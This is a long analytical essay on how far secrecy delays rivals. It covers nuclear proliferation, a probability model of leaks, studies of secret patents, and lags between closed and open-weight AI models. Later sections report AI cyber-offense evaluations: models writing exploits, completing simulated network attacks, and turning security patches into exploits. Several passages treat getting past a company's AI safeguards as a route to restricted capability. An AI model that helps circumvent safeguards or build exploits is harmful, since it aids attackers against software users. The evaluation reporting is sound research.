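Kemp's cases do not fully support his conclusion, however. Several of the countries that built their own centrifuges, such as Australia, Italy and Sweden, had good universities and plenty of industry, so their success is weak evidence of what a country without either could do. Building a few working machines is also much easier than building a plant that runs for months without breaking down. And governments that wanted bombs usually chose to buy centrifuge parts from abroad, presumably to save time, even though buying them was illegal, expensive and likely to attract spies.

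### What the Khan network sold

The most successful buyer was Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. In the early 1970s he worked in the Netherlands for a company that did research for Urenco, the enrichment firm set up by Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany. He saw classified centrifuge designs and helped translate some of them. At the end of 1975 he went home with copies of the designs and, just as usefully, knowledge of which European companies made the parts. Pakistani workshops could not yet make everything in the drawings, but engineers at those companies already knew how. By the mid-1980s Pakistan could enrich uranium for weapons.

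Khan and his associates later sold centrifuges, parts and advice to Iran, Libya and North Korea. These were much more useful than drawings alone. A buyer could take a finished machine apart and measure it, order a component that its own workers kept spoiling, or ask someone with experience why the machine kept breaking. Iraq, which was not one of Khan's main customers, hired German centrifuge engineers in the late 1980s and had a working prototype within a few years, before the 1991 Gulf War ended its programme.

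Libya made little progress towards a bomb despite having a generous supplier. It bought complete centrifuges, parts for thousands more, and documents describing a bomb. In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying more parts, and in December Libya gave up the programme. By then it had run only a few small groups of centrifuges, and much of the equipment was still in boxes. Kemp attributes the failure to Libya's political and bureaucratic institutions. Secrecy can hardly explain it, since Libya had been able to buy secret information.

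Iran did better, but slowly. It bought centrifuge drawings and parts from the network in 1987, but announced only in April 2006 that it had enriched uranium to the level used in power stations. It suspended the work for part of that time while it negotiated with European governments. Even so, its engineers needed many years to make reliable machines from a design that had worked in Europe in the 1970s.

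### Why later projects took longer

The political scientist Jacques Hymans found that later nuclear weapons projects took longer than earlier ones, the opposite of what one would expect if technology was making the bomb easier to build. Successful projects that began before 1970 took about seven years on average, and successful ones that began afterwards took about seventeen. All seven of the countries he counted in the earlier period got the bomb, compared with three of the ten in the later one.

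Hymans blames bad management. Many of the later projects were run under rulers who governed through personal favour and interfered with their scientists. These rulers may demand a bomb by an impossible date, or punish the first person who admits to a problem. The scientists then learn to hide their mistakes, and the good ones lose interest or leave. The Soviet project is hard to square with this explanation, because it succeeded even though Beria ran it and frightened everyone in it. Hymans's defenders can reply that Kurchatov and his colleagues had a good deal of freedom to decide scientific questions among themselves.

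Lisa Langdon Koch, another political scientist, gives much more of the credit to supply controls. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, countries exporting nuclear technology agreed to stricter rules. A government that could no longer order a plant openly had to smuggle one in pieces, make inferior parts at home, or start again with another method. Such controls could slow a project by years without stopping it. They could also make its managers look less competent than they were, because the managers had to struggle with equipment that an earlier project might simply have bought.

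The two explanations are hard to separate because exporters tightened the rules around the time poorer and more autocratic governments were starting projects. Hymans's average for later projects also rests on only three successes, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea. If one had finished nine years sooner, the average would have been fourteen years instead of seventeen. The average also depends on when a project is considered complete. Pakistan could probably have assembled a bomb more than a decade before it tested one in 1998.

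Kemp's view of Libya suggests that controls and mismanagement may each make the other worse, because a well-run project can find a substitute for a part it can't buy, while a badly run one may wait years for it. If so, the ten extra years can't be divided neatly between them. Controls could also have added more than ten years, because without them later countries might have used better technology to finish in less than seven. Controls probably delayed a typical project by a few years, but this is a guess.

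### Countries that could have built one and didn't

These delays affected only countries that were trying to build a bomb. In a 2023 article for Asterisk, Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear risk, says that about two dozen countries keep some ability to build one as a precaution, while only nine have one. The two dozen already have most of the knowledge they would need, so secrecy cannot be what stops countries such as Sweden and Japan from becoming nuclear powers.

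Forecasters in the 1960s went wrong mainly because they assumed that countries would build the bomb once they could. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted the temptation, but there were then very few countries to generalise from. In February 1963 Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, gave Kennedy a list of eight countries that might have nuclear weapons within ten years: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Only China and Israel had them by 1973. India tested a device the following year, and South Africa built six weapons and then dismantled them in 1989. The other four never built any, although all had the industry to do so.

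Robichaud thinks most governments weighed the benefits and drawbacks of the bomb and decided against it. The United States promised to protect its allies in Europe and Asia if they did not acquire the bomb, and the Soviet Union kept its allies from acquiring it. Governments that defied the rules risked sanctions or military attack, as when Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria. Kemp adds that many countries seem content to know they could build a bomb if they needed one.

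The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 helped, though not much at first. Robichaud compares the early treaty to a white picket fence. France, China, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa stayed out, and inspectors checked only what members declared. Over time 191 countries joined, and a country with the bomb came to look like an outcast. It is hard to say how much of this change the treaty caused, because a government that had already decided against the bomb gave up little by signing.

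Materials matter more than secrecy because every route to a bomb needs them, and governments can watch for the plants that make them. Robichaud calls plutonium and enriched uranium the limiting factor, as he thinks computing power may be for AI. The Soviet Union had bomb plans in 1945 but still had to search for uranium. Expensive plants also reduce demand. A government that might accept a bomb as a gift may decide one isn't worth ten years and several billion dollars, so some apparent restraint is a response to the price.

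Lack of demand therefore probably explains most of the difference between nine nuclear states and the 15 or 20 that Kennedy feared. The next most important factor is the difficulty of getting the material, which export controls have increased since the 1970s. Skill and management explain why some governments that tried were slow or failed. Secrecy about the bomb's design mattered least. It may have delayed a country that started in the 1960s by zero to three years, and later ones by less, as more information became public. Secrecy about enrichment probably mattered more, at least until centrifuge designs began to circulate, but nobody has a good estimate of how much.

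A delay of a few years can still change which countries get the bomb, if their leaders or circumstances change in the meantime. Libya first sought nuclear weapons around 1970, and more than thirty years later the same ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, traded the programme for better relations with the West. If his engineers had been faster, he would have had a bomb to bargain with and might have kept it.

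## Estimating the delay, and why the estimates are weak

Most estimates of the delay so far are guesses with wide ranges, such as zero to three years for tabun and zero to five for everyday encryption. Basic probability theory shows how leaks, independent discovery and missing materials combine to produce a delay, but historians have had great trouble finding the numbers to put into the formula.

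### A simple model

Suppose a rival wants something that another country is keeping secret. Its own scientists may discover it, at a rate of a per year, or someone may leak it, at a rate of b per year. Assume that neither rate ever changes and that neither affects the other. The total hazard rate is then r = a + b, and

chance that the secret survives t years = e^(−rt)

average life of the secret = 1/r

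The average is 1/r because events that happen 0.4 times a year, for example, come two and a half years apart on average. (The earlier table of yearly chances counted the risk once a year, while this formula counts it continuously. A rate of 0.25 means a 22 per cent chance of losing the secret within a year.)

With invented rates of a = 0.15 per year for independent discovery and b = 0.25 per year for leaks, the combined rate is 0.4 per year, so the secret lasts 2.5 years on average. If the government stops every leak, only independent discovery is left, and the average rises to 1/0.15, or 6.7 years, which is 4.2 years longer.

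The rival also needs materials. Suppose that it takes M = 4 years to build its plants, whatever it knows, and that it can build them while it is still looking for the secret. If it has the secret by the end of year four, it finishes then. Otherwise it has to keep waiting. The chance that it is still waiting after M years is e^(−rM). Because the rates are constant, a secret that has already survived four years will last another 1/r years on average, just like a new one. So

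expected finishing date = M + e^(−rM)/r

With leaks, there is a 20 per cent chance that the rival still lacks the secret after four years, in which case it waits another 2.5 years on average. This adds half a year to the four years of building, so the expected finishing time is 4.5 years. Without leaks, the chance is 55 per cent and the average further wait is 6.7 years, which adds 3.7 years and raises the expected finishing time to 7.7 years. Stopping leaks therefore delays the rival by an expected 3.2 years. The secret lasts 4.2 years longer on average, but some of that extra time passes while the rival is still building.

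If the country had published the secret at the start, the rival would have finished in four years. Secrecy therefore delays it by half a year if there are leaks, even though the secret lasts 2.5 years on average. The longer the materials take, the less there is to gain from stopping leaks:

| Years needed for materials | Expected finish with leaks | Expected finish without leaks | Years gained by stopping leaks |
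|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 6.7 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 6.9 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 7.7 | 3.2 |
| 8 | 8.1 | 10.0 | 1.9 |

These estimates assume that the rival can build before it has the secret. That is true of a country that produces plutonium while it still lacks a bomb design, but not of one that doesn't yet know how to build a reactor. If the secret has to come first, the time to get it and the time to build add up to 6.5 years with leaks and 10.7 without, so stopping leaks delays the rival by the full 4.2 years.

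### Where constant rates mislead

If the rates are constant, a secret that has lasted thirty years is as likely to come out in the next year as one that is a week old. But rates change in practice. For example, independent discovery of nerve agents became much more likely after 1945 as more chemists worked on similar compounds. Leaks may become rarer as the people who know a secret retire, or more common as a project hires more people.

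Rates also differ from one secret to another, and using their average in the formula gives the wrong answer. Suppose half of a government's secrets have a rate of 0.7 and the other half a rate of 0.1. The average rate is 0.4, as before, so the formula gives an average life of 2.5 years. The true average is 5.7 years, because the risky secrets last 1.4 years on average and the safe ones last ten. After four years, more than nine in ten of the surviving secrets are safe ones, so an old secret will probably last longer from then on than a new one.

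Leaks and discoveries also affect each other. News of American interest in the hydrogen bomb encouraged the Soviet search for one, so stopping that leak would have made independent discovery less likely and lengthened the delay beyond the formula's estimate. But a government that gets nothing from its spies may hire more scientists, which would make discovery more likely and shorten the delay.

The formula also doesn't account for a secret that leaks in parts, as the plutonium bomb did through Fuchs, or for a leak that nobody acts on, such as the 1943 British report on a new German gas.

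### Estimating the chance of a leak

Using the formula requires a value for b. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate how likely a secret is to leak given the number of people who know it. He wanted to show that a huge hoax, such as a faked moon landing, would soon be exposed, but his method could apply to any shared secret.

Grimes assumes that every insider has the same small chance, p, of giving the secret away in a year, whether by accident or on purpose, and that one leak is enough. If there are N insiders, the chance that at least one of them leaks it in a year is

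φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

He then uses φ as the yearly leak rate, like b in the simple model. The chance that the secret leaks within t years is 1 − e^(−φt).

To estimate p, he took three scandals and assumed each had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. The first was PRISM, the NSA's programme for spying on internet users, which Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. The second was the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left black men with syphilis untreated even after penicillin was known to cure it. The third was the FBI laboratory's use of unsound forensic tests.

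| Scandal | People counted as insiders | Years until exposure | Yearly chance of a leak per insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 in a million |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 in a million |
| FBI laboratory | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

Grimes used the lowest rate and calculated that about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with no more than a 5 per cent chance of exposure. At the FBI rate, the limit would be 42 people.

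Los Alamos provides a rough check. For 5,000 insiders, the lowest rate gives an average wait of almost fifty years for a leak, and the highest gives about seventeen months. At least four people at the laboratory spied for the Soviet Union within about three years of its opening, so the highest rate fits much better. The comparison isn't exact, because many of the staff didn't know how the bomb worked, and Grimes was estimating how soon the public would find out. But for a government trying to delay a rival, a spy is a greater concern than a newspaper story the rival ignores.

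Grimes also modelled secrets whose insiders gradually die. In *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a comment on the journal's website, the reader nmrqip (2016) pointed out that some of Grimes's curves showed the chance of a secret having come out falling over time, which is impossible. In *Correction*, Grimes (2016) replaced the faulty formula. His main results didn't change, because they assumed a constant number of insiders. The corrected version reappears in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, which acknowledges that its process is "memoryless", meaning that a secret's age makes no difference. Oddly, as in the original, the chance of exposure takes about three years to reach 95 per cent even if a billion people know the secret, because φ is a probability and can't be more than one.

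The data are a bigger problem than the mathematics. Martin Robbins, commenting on the journal's website, objected that nobody could get a general leak rate from three cases when one rate was more than fifty times the others. Chris Bauch, the paper's editor, replied that three estimates were better than none. That would be true if the cases were reasonably alike, but Hagen (2022) argues in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that they weren't. The Tuskegee researchers had published their work in scientific journals, the FBI scandal was fairly low-level malpractice, and Snowden took extraordinary risks.

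Hagen also reports M Dentith's objection that the people who exposed the three scandals were not conspirators themselves. Hagen finds this only partly convincing, because all three worked in or for the institutions concerned and were better placed than outsiders to discover what was happening.

Counting the insiders is even harder. Grimes counted all NSA staff, though he knew that far fewer people would have been aware of PRISM, because he wanted a minimum for p, the leak rate per person. If only 300 of the 30,000 knew, p would be a hundred times higher. A government that applied his rate to the few hundred people who knew a secret could therefore badly underestimate the risk of a leak. Hagen objects that Grimes made the opposite error with the moon landing by counting all 411,000 people who worked for NASA, when perhaps only a few hundred could have revealed a hoax.

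An article in the magazine Little Atoms questioned whether a person's chance of leaking a secret stays the same for life, since some secrets matter less over time. It also noted that secrets can still leak after a person dies, because people leave papers in attics.

### The missing date and the missing secrets

Archives can show when a rival gained a capability, but historians have to estimate when it would have done so under different circumstances. Holloway based his dates partly on the strength of Soviet physics, while Gordin declined to guess. The estimates for public-key cryptography and tabun assume that outsiders would have worked at the same pace as GCHQ and IG Farben.

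Later events can't show which estimate of the delay was right. The CIA learned in September 1949 that its forecasts had put the Soviet bomb too late, and it could try to work out why, but Holloway's dates can never be checked in this way. Even the short delay of the H5N1 papers is uncertain by several months.

Secrets that are still kept are also missing from the evidence. Suppose a government has 100 secrets, each with a total hazard rate of 0.1 per year, so that they last ten years on average. After ten years, about 63 will have come out, at an average age of 4.2 years. A historian who studies only those will conclude that secrets last about four years, less than half the true average.

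A standard correction is to add up the time all the secrets have survived, including those still kept, and divide it by the number lost. The 100 secrets have lasted a combined 632 years or so, and dividing that by 63 again gives about ten years. But the historian needs to know how many secrets there were to begin with, and usually only the government knows that. Grimes accepts that his use of exposed scandals may have made his leak rates too high. He thinks his other choices more than offset this, but he can't test that without a list of the secrets still kept.

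### Witnesses with something to gain

In the 1990s, Russian intelligence veterans and physicists argued over who deserved credit for the Soviet bombs, so both groups had a reason to care how much time the spies had saved.

Intelligence officers and physicists could give different accounts without lying. The officers could remember how much material had reached Moscow but could not know how quickly the physicists would have managed without it, and many of the physicists had never known about the material. American officials who had guarded the secrets would like to think that secrecy had worked, while politicians who wanted tighter security had reason to stress how much the spies had given away.

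Documents written at the time are usually better evidence than statements people made after the quarrel began. An admission that reduces the speaker's own credit, such as Khariton's about copying the American design, is also stronger evidence than a boast.

### Overlapping restrictions and absent rivals

When several restrictions apply at once, it may be impossible to say how much of the delay each one caused. Suppose a rival needs both a recipe and a machine, and for the same five years secrecy keeps it from getting the recipe and an export control keeps it from getting the machine. Lifting only one restriction would not shorten the delay, so a historian who studied each one separately would conclude that neither caused any delay, even though together they caused five years of it.

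The second obstacle doesn't have to be a restriction. For encryption it may have been customers' indifference to security, and for some nuclear programmes it may have been bad management.

If no rival wanted the weapon, as may have been true of the Novichoks, there is no delay to measure. Recording a delay of zero would be misleading, though, because secrecy might have held back a rival that tried. Secrecy can also be why nobody tried, since a government can't want a weapon it has never heard of. Records of budgets, purchases and failed experiments can show whether a government was trying, but one that was trying in secret will have hidden those too.

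### Choosing the dates

An estimated leak rate can depend heavily on which event is counted as the start of the secret, even when every date is correct. Grimes treated the FBI forensics scandal as a secret that lasted six years, from 1992, when the FBI scientist Frederic Whitehurst began writing to his superiors about the faulty tests, to 1998, when the scandal came out. That was a sensible choice, because the FBI could hardly have concealed a problem it didn't know about. But counting from 1932, when the FBI set up its forensic laboratory, would have made the period 66 years and the estimated leak rate more than ten times lower.

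For public-key cryptography, supporters of secrecy will be tempted to cite GCHQ's 27 years of silence, while critics will be tempted to cite the two years between Williamson's method and Diffie and Hellman's. Researchers can reduce this temptation by choosing which events to measure between before calculating the interval.

### Secret patents in the Second World War

No one can observe how weapons knowledge would have spread during the Cold War without secrecy. The closest thing to an experiment comes from patents, because the American government has kept thousands of inventions secret for different lengths of time and left records of many of them.

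In July 1940 Congress allowed the Patent Office to order an inventor to keep an application secret if publishing it might harm national defence. By the end of the war, officials had issued about 11,200 orders, roughly one for every 25 applications. In some fields, such as radar and synthetic rubber, the orders covered more than half the applications in the peak year. The government cancelled almost all the remaining orders on 30 November 1945. An application from 1940 could therefore have been secret for five years, and one from early 1945 for only a few months.

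Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used this difference to study the effects of secrecy. Officials had picked out the more important inventions to keep secret, so comparing secret patents directly with ordinary ones would have been misleading. Instead, he measured the gap between secret and ordinary patents from the same field and year, and checked whether it differed between early and late applications. This works as long as officials didn't change their standards during the war, and he found little sign that they had.

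The secrecy orders added about two and a half years to the time it took to get a patent for applications filed in 1940, roughly doubling it. They added ten months for applications filed in 1943 and nothing measurable for 1945. Longer secrecy also meant less later work on the same ideas for companies and inventors without contracts from the government's main wartime research agency. Relative to ordinary patents, their secret patents from 1945 were 13 percentage points more likely ever to be cited by a later patent than those from 1940. There was no such effect for all patents taken together, or for the agency's contractors, perhaps because contractors could get permission to share secret inventions.

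Some companies seem to have changed direction after the war. Those with secrecy orders on a large share of their patent applications in a field were more likely to stop patenting in it, and the difference lasted until at least 1960. Gross also searched the catalogues of Du Pont, the largest American chemical company, for new chemical terms from wartime patents. About a tenth of the terms from ordinary patents appeared, but almost none from secret patents did in 1944 or 1946. By 1949 the difference was no longer significant. This suggests that secrecy delayed some products by a few years, but the evidence comes from only one company.

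Gross thinks the orders kept sensitive technology out of public view. New words from the titles of secret patents became more common in books and in other patents from 1945, when the orders ended. But the government relaxed other wartime secrecy at about the same time, which could explain part of the increase. A word's absence from American books also doesn't show that an enemy lacked the technology. Germany, for example, had its own radar throughout the war, even though radar was one of the fields with the most secrecy orders.

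### Secret patents after 1951

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 made the system permanent. The government has to renew each secrecy order every year, and once it lifts an order, the inventor can get a patent. *Do patents enable disclosure?* (de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri, 2024) found 2,542 patents filed between 1982 and 2000 that had once been secret. The orders lasted 4.1 years on average, and the longest lasted 23.

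Other inventors can't cite a patent they aren't allowed to see, so the researchers studied the earlier patents that each secret invention had built on. If publishing the invention would have inspired further work, some of that work would probably have cited those earlier patents too. The researchers matched these earlier patents with others from the same field and year that had received as many citations by then, but that a published invention had built on.

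For orders that lasted at least three years, the main comparison covered 505 patents behind secret inventions and 1,244 behind published ones. While the orders were in force, the patents behind secret inventions received about 1.35 fewer citations each. The researchers report this as a 41 per cent reduction, based on the average of 3.3 citations across both groups. It is 36 per cent if based on the unaffected group's average of 3.7, and another statistical method gave 29 per cent. The gap remained five years after the secret patents were published, so the missing work was not just delayed.

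They also looked at orders lasting less than a year. These should have had no effect, because the Patent Office didn't publish applications at the time and usually took about two years to grant a patent. They found no significant difference, which makes it less likely that the patents on secret inventions would have been cited less even without secrecy. Companies without defence research contracts also cited the patents on secret inventions less, which counts against the explanation that defence contractors were still inventing but had stopped applying for patents.

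The simple model can roughly convert a loss of citations into a delay. If useful follow-up inventions arrive at a steady rate and secrecy cuts that rate by 29 to 41 per cent, the average wait for the next one becomes 41 to 69 per cent longer, so a two-year wait would become about 2.8 to 3.4 years. This treats every citation as equally important, but secrecy might affect the inventions most useful to a weapons programme more or less than the rest.

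The study by de Rassenfosse and colleagues includes only secrecy orders that the government eventually lifted, so the secrets the government most wanted to keep may be missing. The study also leaves out foreign citations, and Gross studied American patents, companies and books. The best measurements of secrecy's effects therefore mostly cover a country's own inventors, not the foreign rivals that secrecy was meant to delay.

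### What a careful estimate should state

Anyone who estimates a delay should name the rival and the step that was delayed, because a first test, a usable weapon and a stockpile can be years apart. They should say which restriction they are removing from the scenario, what they assume would have happened instead, and from what date. They should give a range and explain what would have to be true for each end to be right. If there is no evidence that anyone wanted the weapon, they should say so and give no estimate.

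Secrecy delayed the Soviet bomb despite the spying. Soviet records of why engineers shut down their reactor would probably narrow the range of estimates for that delay more than another memoir by a spy or a physicist would.

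## How long restricted AI capabilities have stayed restricted

Since 2019, when an AI company has restricted a model, other developers have usually published something comparable within two to seven months. A company can restrict a model by keeping it to itself, lending it to chosen partners, or selling access to everyone while keeping the weights private. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model without the company knowing. A company that keeps the weights private can also add safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests and banning customers who misuse it.

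### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text. OpenAI held back the largest version because it feared people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It published a much smaller version and a paper on how the model worked, and planned to release larger versions in stages while it watched for misuse.

In June a student in Munich announced that he had made his own version of the full model and would publish it, but then decided not to. On 22 August two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a model of the same size, which they had trained with roughly $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI released the original on 5 November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

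OpenAI withheld its largest model for 264 days, but the public had a substitute after 189 days, or about six months. OpenAI had published the method, so anyone with some skill and the money for computing could follow it. The student's restraint made no more difference than Fermi's did in 1939, because in both cases another team published anyway. Few people seem to have wanted the full model for anything harmful, so it is hard to name anyone whom the six months delayed.

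### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

OpenAI withheld much more five years later, when it released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. It had trained the model to reason at length before answering. Paying customers could use o1-preview, but OpenAI did not publish the weights or training details, and it hid the full reasoning from users, partly to protect its lead over competitors. It did announce that the approach worked and that the model did better when it reasoned for longer, which gave away the existence secret but not the design knowledge.

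DeepSeek, a Chinese company, previewed its own reasoning model ten weeks later. On 20 January 2025 it published the weights of the finished model, R1, with a paper describing how the model was trained. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts R1's lag behind the closed models at 130 days.

People who wanted to run such a model on their own computers had to wait the full 130 days because OpenAI kept the weights private. Secrecy about the method delayed DeepSeek by less than that. DeepSeek would have needed time to train a model even if it had known OpenAI's method, and its preview suggests that it had worked out most of the method by November.

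GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took longer to match. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* compares models on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and finds that more than a year passed before an open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3 405B, matched GPT-4. One likely reason is the amount of computing required. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that training GPT-4 took about 26 times as much computing as training Llama 2, the largest model Meta had published by the summer of 2023. Meta knew that a model like GPT-4 was possible but had not yet spent enough on computing to build one, much as the Soviet Union had bomb plans before it had plutonium. DeepSeek was better placed when o1 appeared because it had almost finished a strong general model that it could train to reason.

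### How to measure the open-weight lag

The open-weight lag is the time between when a capability first appears in a closed model and when it appears in an open-weight one. Raschka calculates it by taking a new open-weight model's score on a general index of AI performance and finding the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high. By this method, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 95 days behind when its weights came out in 2026, and its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind on 4 November. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind on 1 December.

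A model's lag is shortest on the day it is released. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, so the lag had grown from 64 days at its release to 93.

Epoch AI avoids this problem by averaging over every day in a period. It combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. The average gap was four months.

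A closed model can score higher than an open-weight one without counting as "significantly better". Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and treated an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5 per cent of the samples. Kimi K2.6, for example, came out in April 2026 with a score of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, but the margins of error overlap so much that Kimi may count as level. If Epoch AI instead requires the open-weight model's score to be higher, the average lag becomes six months.

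Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger than its estimates. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers train harder for the public ones. Closed laboratories also do not always release their best models. For instance, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and neither method counts that time.

The measured lag also depends heavily on the choice of test. Raschka puts Llama 3.1 405B only 71 days behind closed models at its release in July 2024, but on WeirdML it had only just matched a model from March 2023. Part of the difference may arise because his data start in May 2024, about 71 days before the release, so he would have missed any earlier closed model that had already reached the same score.

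### What the lag leaves out

The lag equals the delay caused by keeping weights private only if the company would otherwise have published them on the day it released the model. Customers could use most of these closed models from the first day with the company's safeguards in place, so the lag measures a delay only in unrestricted use. Someone who gets past the safeguards does not have to wait for an open-weight model.

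The lag also depends on which companies choose to publish their models' weights. Alibaba publishes many of its models but kept the weights of Qwen3-Max private. Meta, which had published the Llama models, withheld the weights of Muse Spark in April 2026. If DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai stopped publishing weights, the lag would start to grow, even though they could still build models just as capable.

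Small groups may have to wait longer, because the best open-weight models need expensive computers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for a home graphics card match the best closed models within about a year. But small groups can rent larger computers, so they may not have to wait the full year.

### The lag on cyber tasks

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones in cyber capabilities. AISI tested two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, on 70 short tasks. The easiest tasks suited a technical person with little knowledge of security, and the hardest normally need ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four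 months before it, and V4-Pro did about as well as one released five months before it.

AISI also tested the models in simulated company networks. The best-known exercise has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours to finish it. GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older, before stalling. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for the next step or because it loses track of what it is doing during a long task. No one was defending the networks, so a model that finishes the exercise might still fail against a well-protected company.

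Together the two kinds of test gave a lag of four to seven months, down from the six to ten months AISI had measured for models released between January and September 2025. AISI warns against applying the result to other capabilities, such as biology. It also says the result can't show whether open-weight models will keep up with the large jump that closed models made in April 2026.

The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation similarly judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model on cyber tasks at its release, but significantly weaker than the best closed American models. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, estimated that the best open-weight models lag the best closed ones by 5.7 months on offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus also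 found that the length of the tasks closed models can complete had been doubling every 5.7 months. Together these figures imply that the best open-weight models can handle tasks about half as long as the best closed ones.

The newest estimate of the cyber lag is somewhat longer than AISI's. In October 2026, Epoch AI applied its method to cyber tests alone and found that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

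Older figures vary even more. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 Epoch AI report that found lags of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the general gap at 4 to 8 months, based on other organisations' data.

| Estimate by | Models or period | What the tests cover | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | January 2023 to October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
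| Epoch AI, May 2026 | January to May 2026 | General ability | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 2 months at release, 3 a month later |

These figures do not show a clear trend. AISI's figure for the lag on cyber tasks fell between 2025 and 2026, while Epoch AI's figure for general ability rose slightly, and a single early or late release could explain either change. A fair range for the lag in 2026 is two to six months for general ability and four to seven months for cyber tasks.

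### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. According to the company, it was the first model that could build sophisticated exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws, from start to finish without human help. Anthropic gave it to selected defenders through Project Glasswing so they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

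Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, write that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and the security company Palo Alto Networks used the model to find and patch flaws. Project Glasswing's members found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an article by Anthropic's own staff. That total is weak evidence of how many flaws the software's owners had repaired by the time attackers could look for them.

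In June the American government banned worldwide access to Mythos and stopped OpenAI from releasing its latest model to the public because it feared cyberattacks. It lifted both measures at the end of the month. The Mythos ban began around the middle of June, so it can have added only about two weeks to the delay.

A rival matched Mythos Preview on one important test almost at once. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, about three weeks at most after Anthropic's announcement. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that it was the second model, after Mythos Preview, to complete one of AISI's simulated network attacks. OpenAI can hardly have copied Mythos Preview in three weeks, so the two companies must have been working towards the same capability separately. OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to the public, so an attacker could get this level of skill without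 being one of Anthropic's partners, but only by getting past OpenAI's safeguards.

Whether an open-weight model has caught up with Mythos Preview depends on the test. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports Anthropic's results from a test of exploiting known flaws in part of the Chrome browser. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August, succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference that could easily be luck. The result on Epoch AI's cyber index is less clear. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, count the lag of six to seven months back from October, which gives March or April, about when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Counting back from GLM-5.3's release in August gives January or February, before the announcement. No open-weight model is publicly known to have finished AISI's 32-step network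 attack.

Z.ai also restricted GLM-5.3 at first. In mid-August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments. By the end of September, anyone could download it.

Attackers therefore waited four to six months for an open-weight model that was close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits. That delay is relative to Anthropic publishing the weights in April, which it was never likely to do. If Anthropic had instead sold the model to everyone with safeguards, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5, attackers would have gained only the help they could get past the safeguards. Compared with that kind of release, the limited release might have delayed attackers by as little as three weeks, because GPT-5.5 was on sale by then.

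A few weeks may still have been useful. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think defenders might not have needed longer, since a company can often patch its software quickly. But users have to install the patch, and a published patch can show attackers where the flaw was. In an October 2026 test listed by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working exploits before users had received the updates, at a cost of about $1,000 each. For flaws like these, a defender's lead has to last until the update reaches users' computers.

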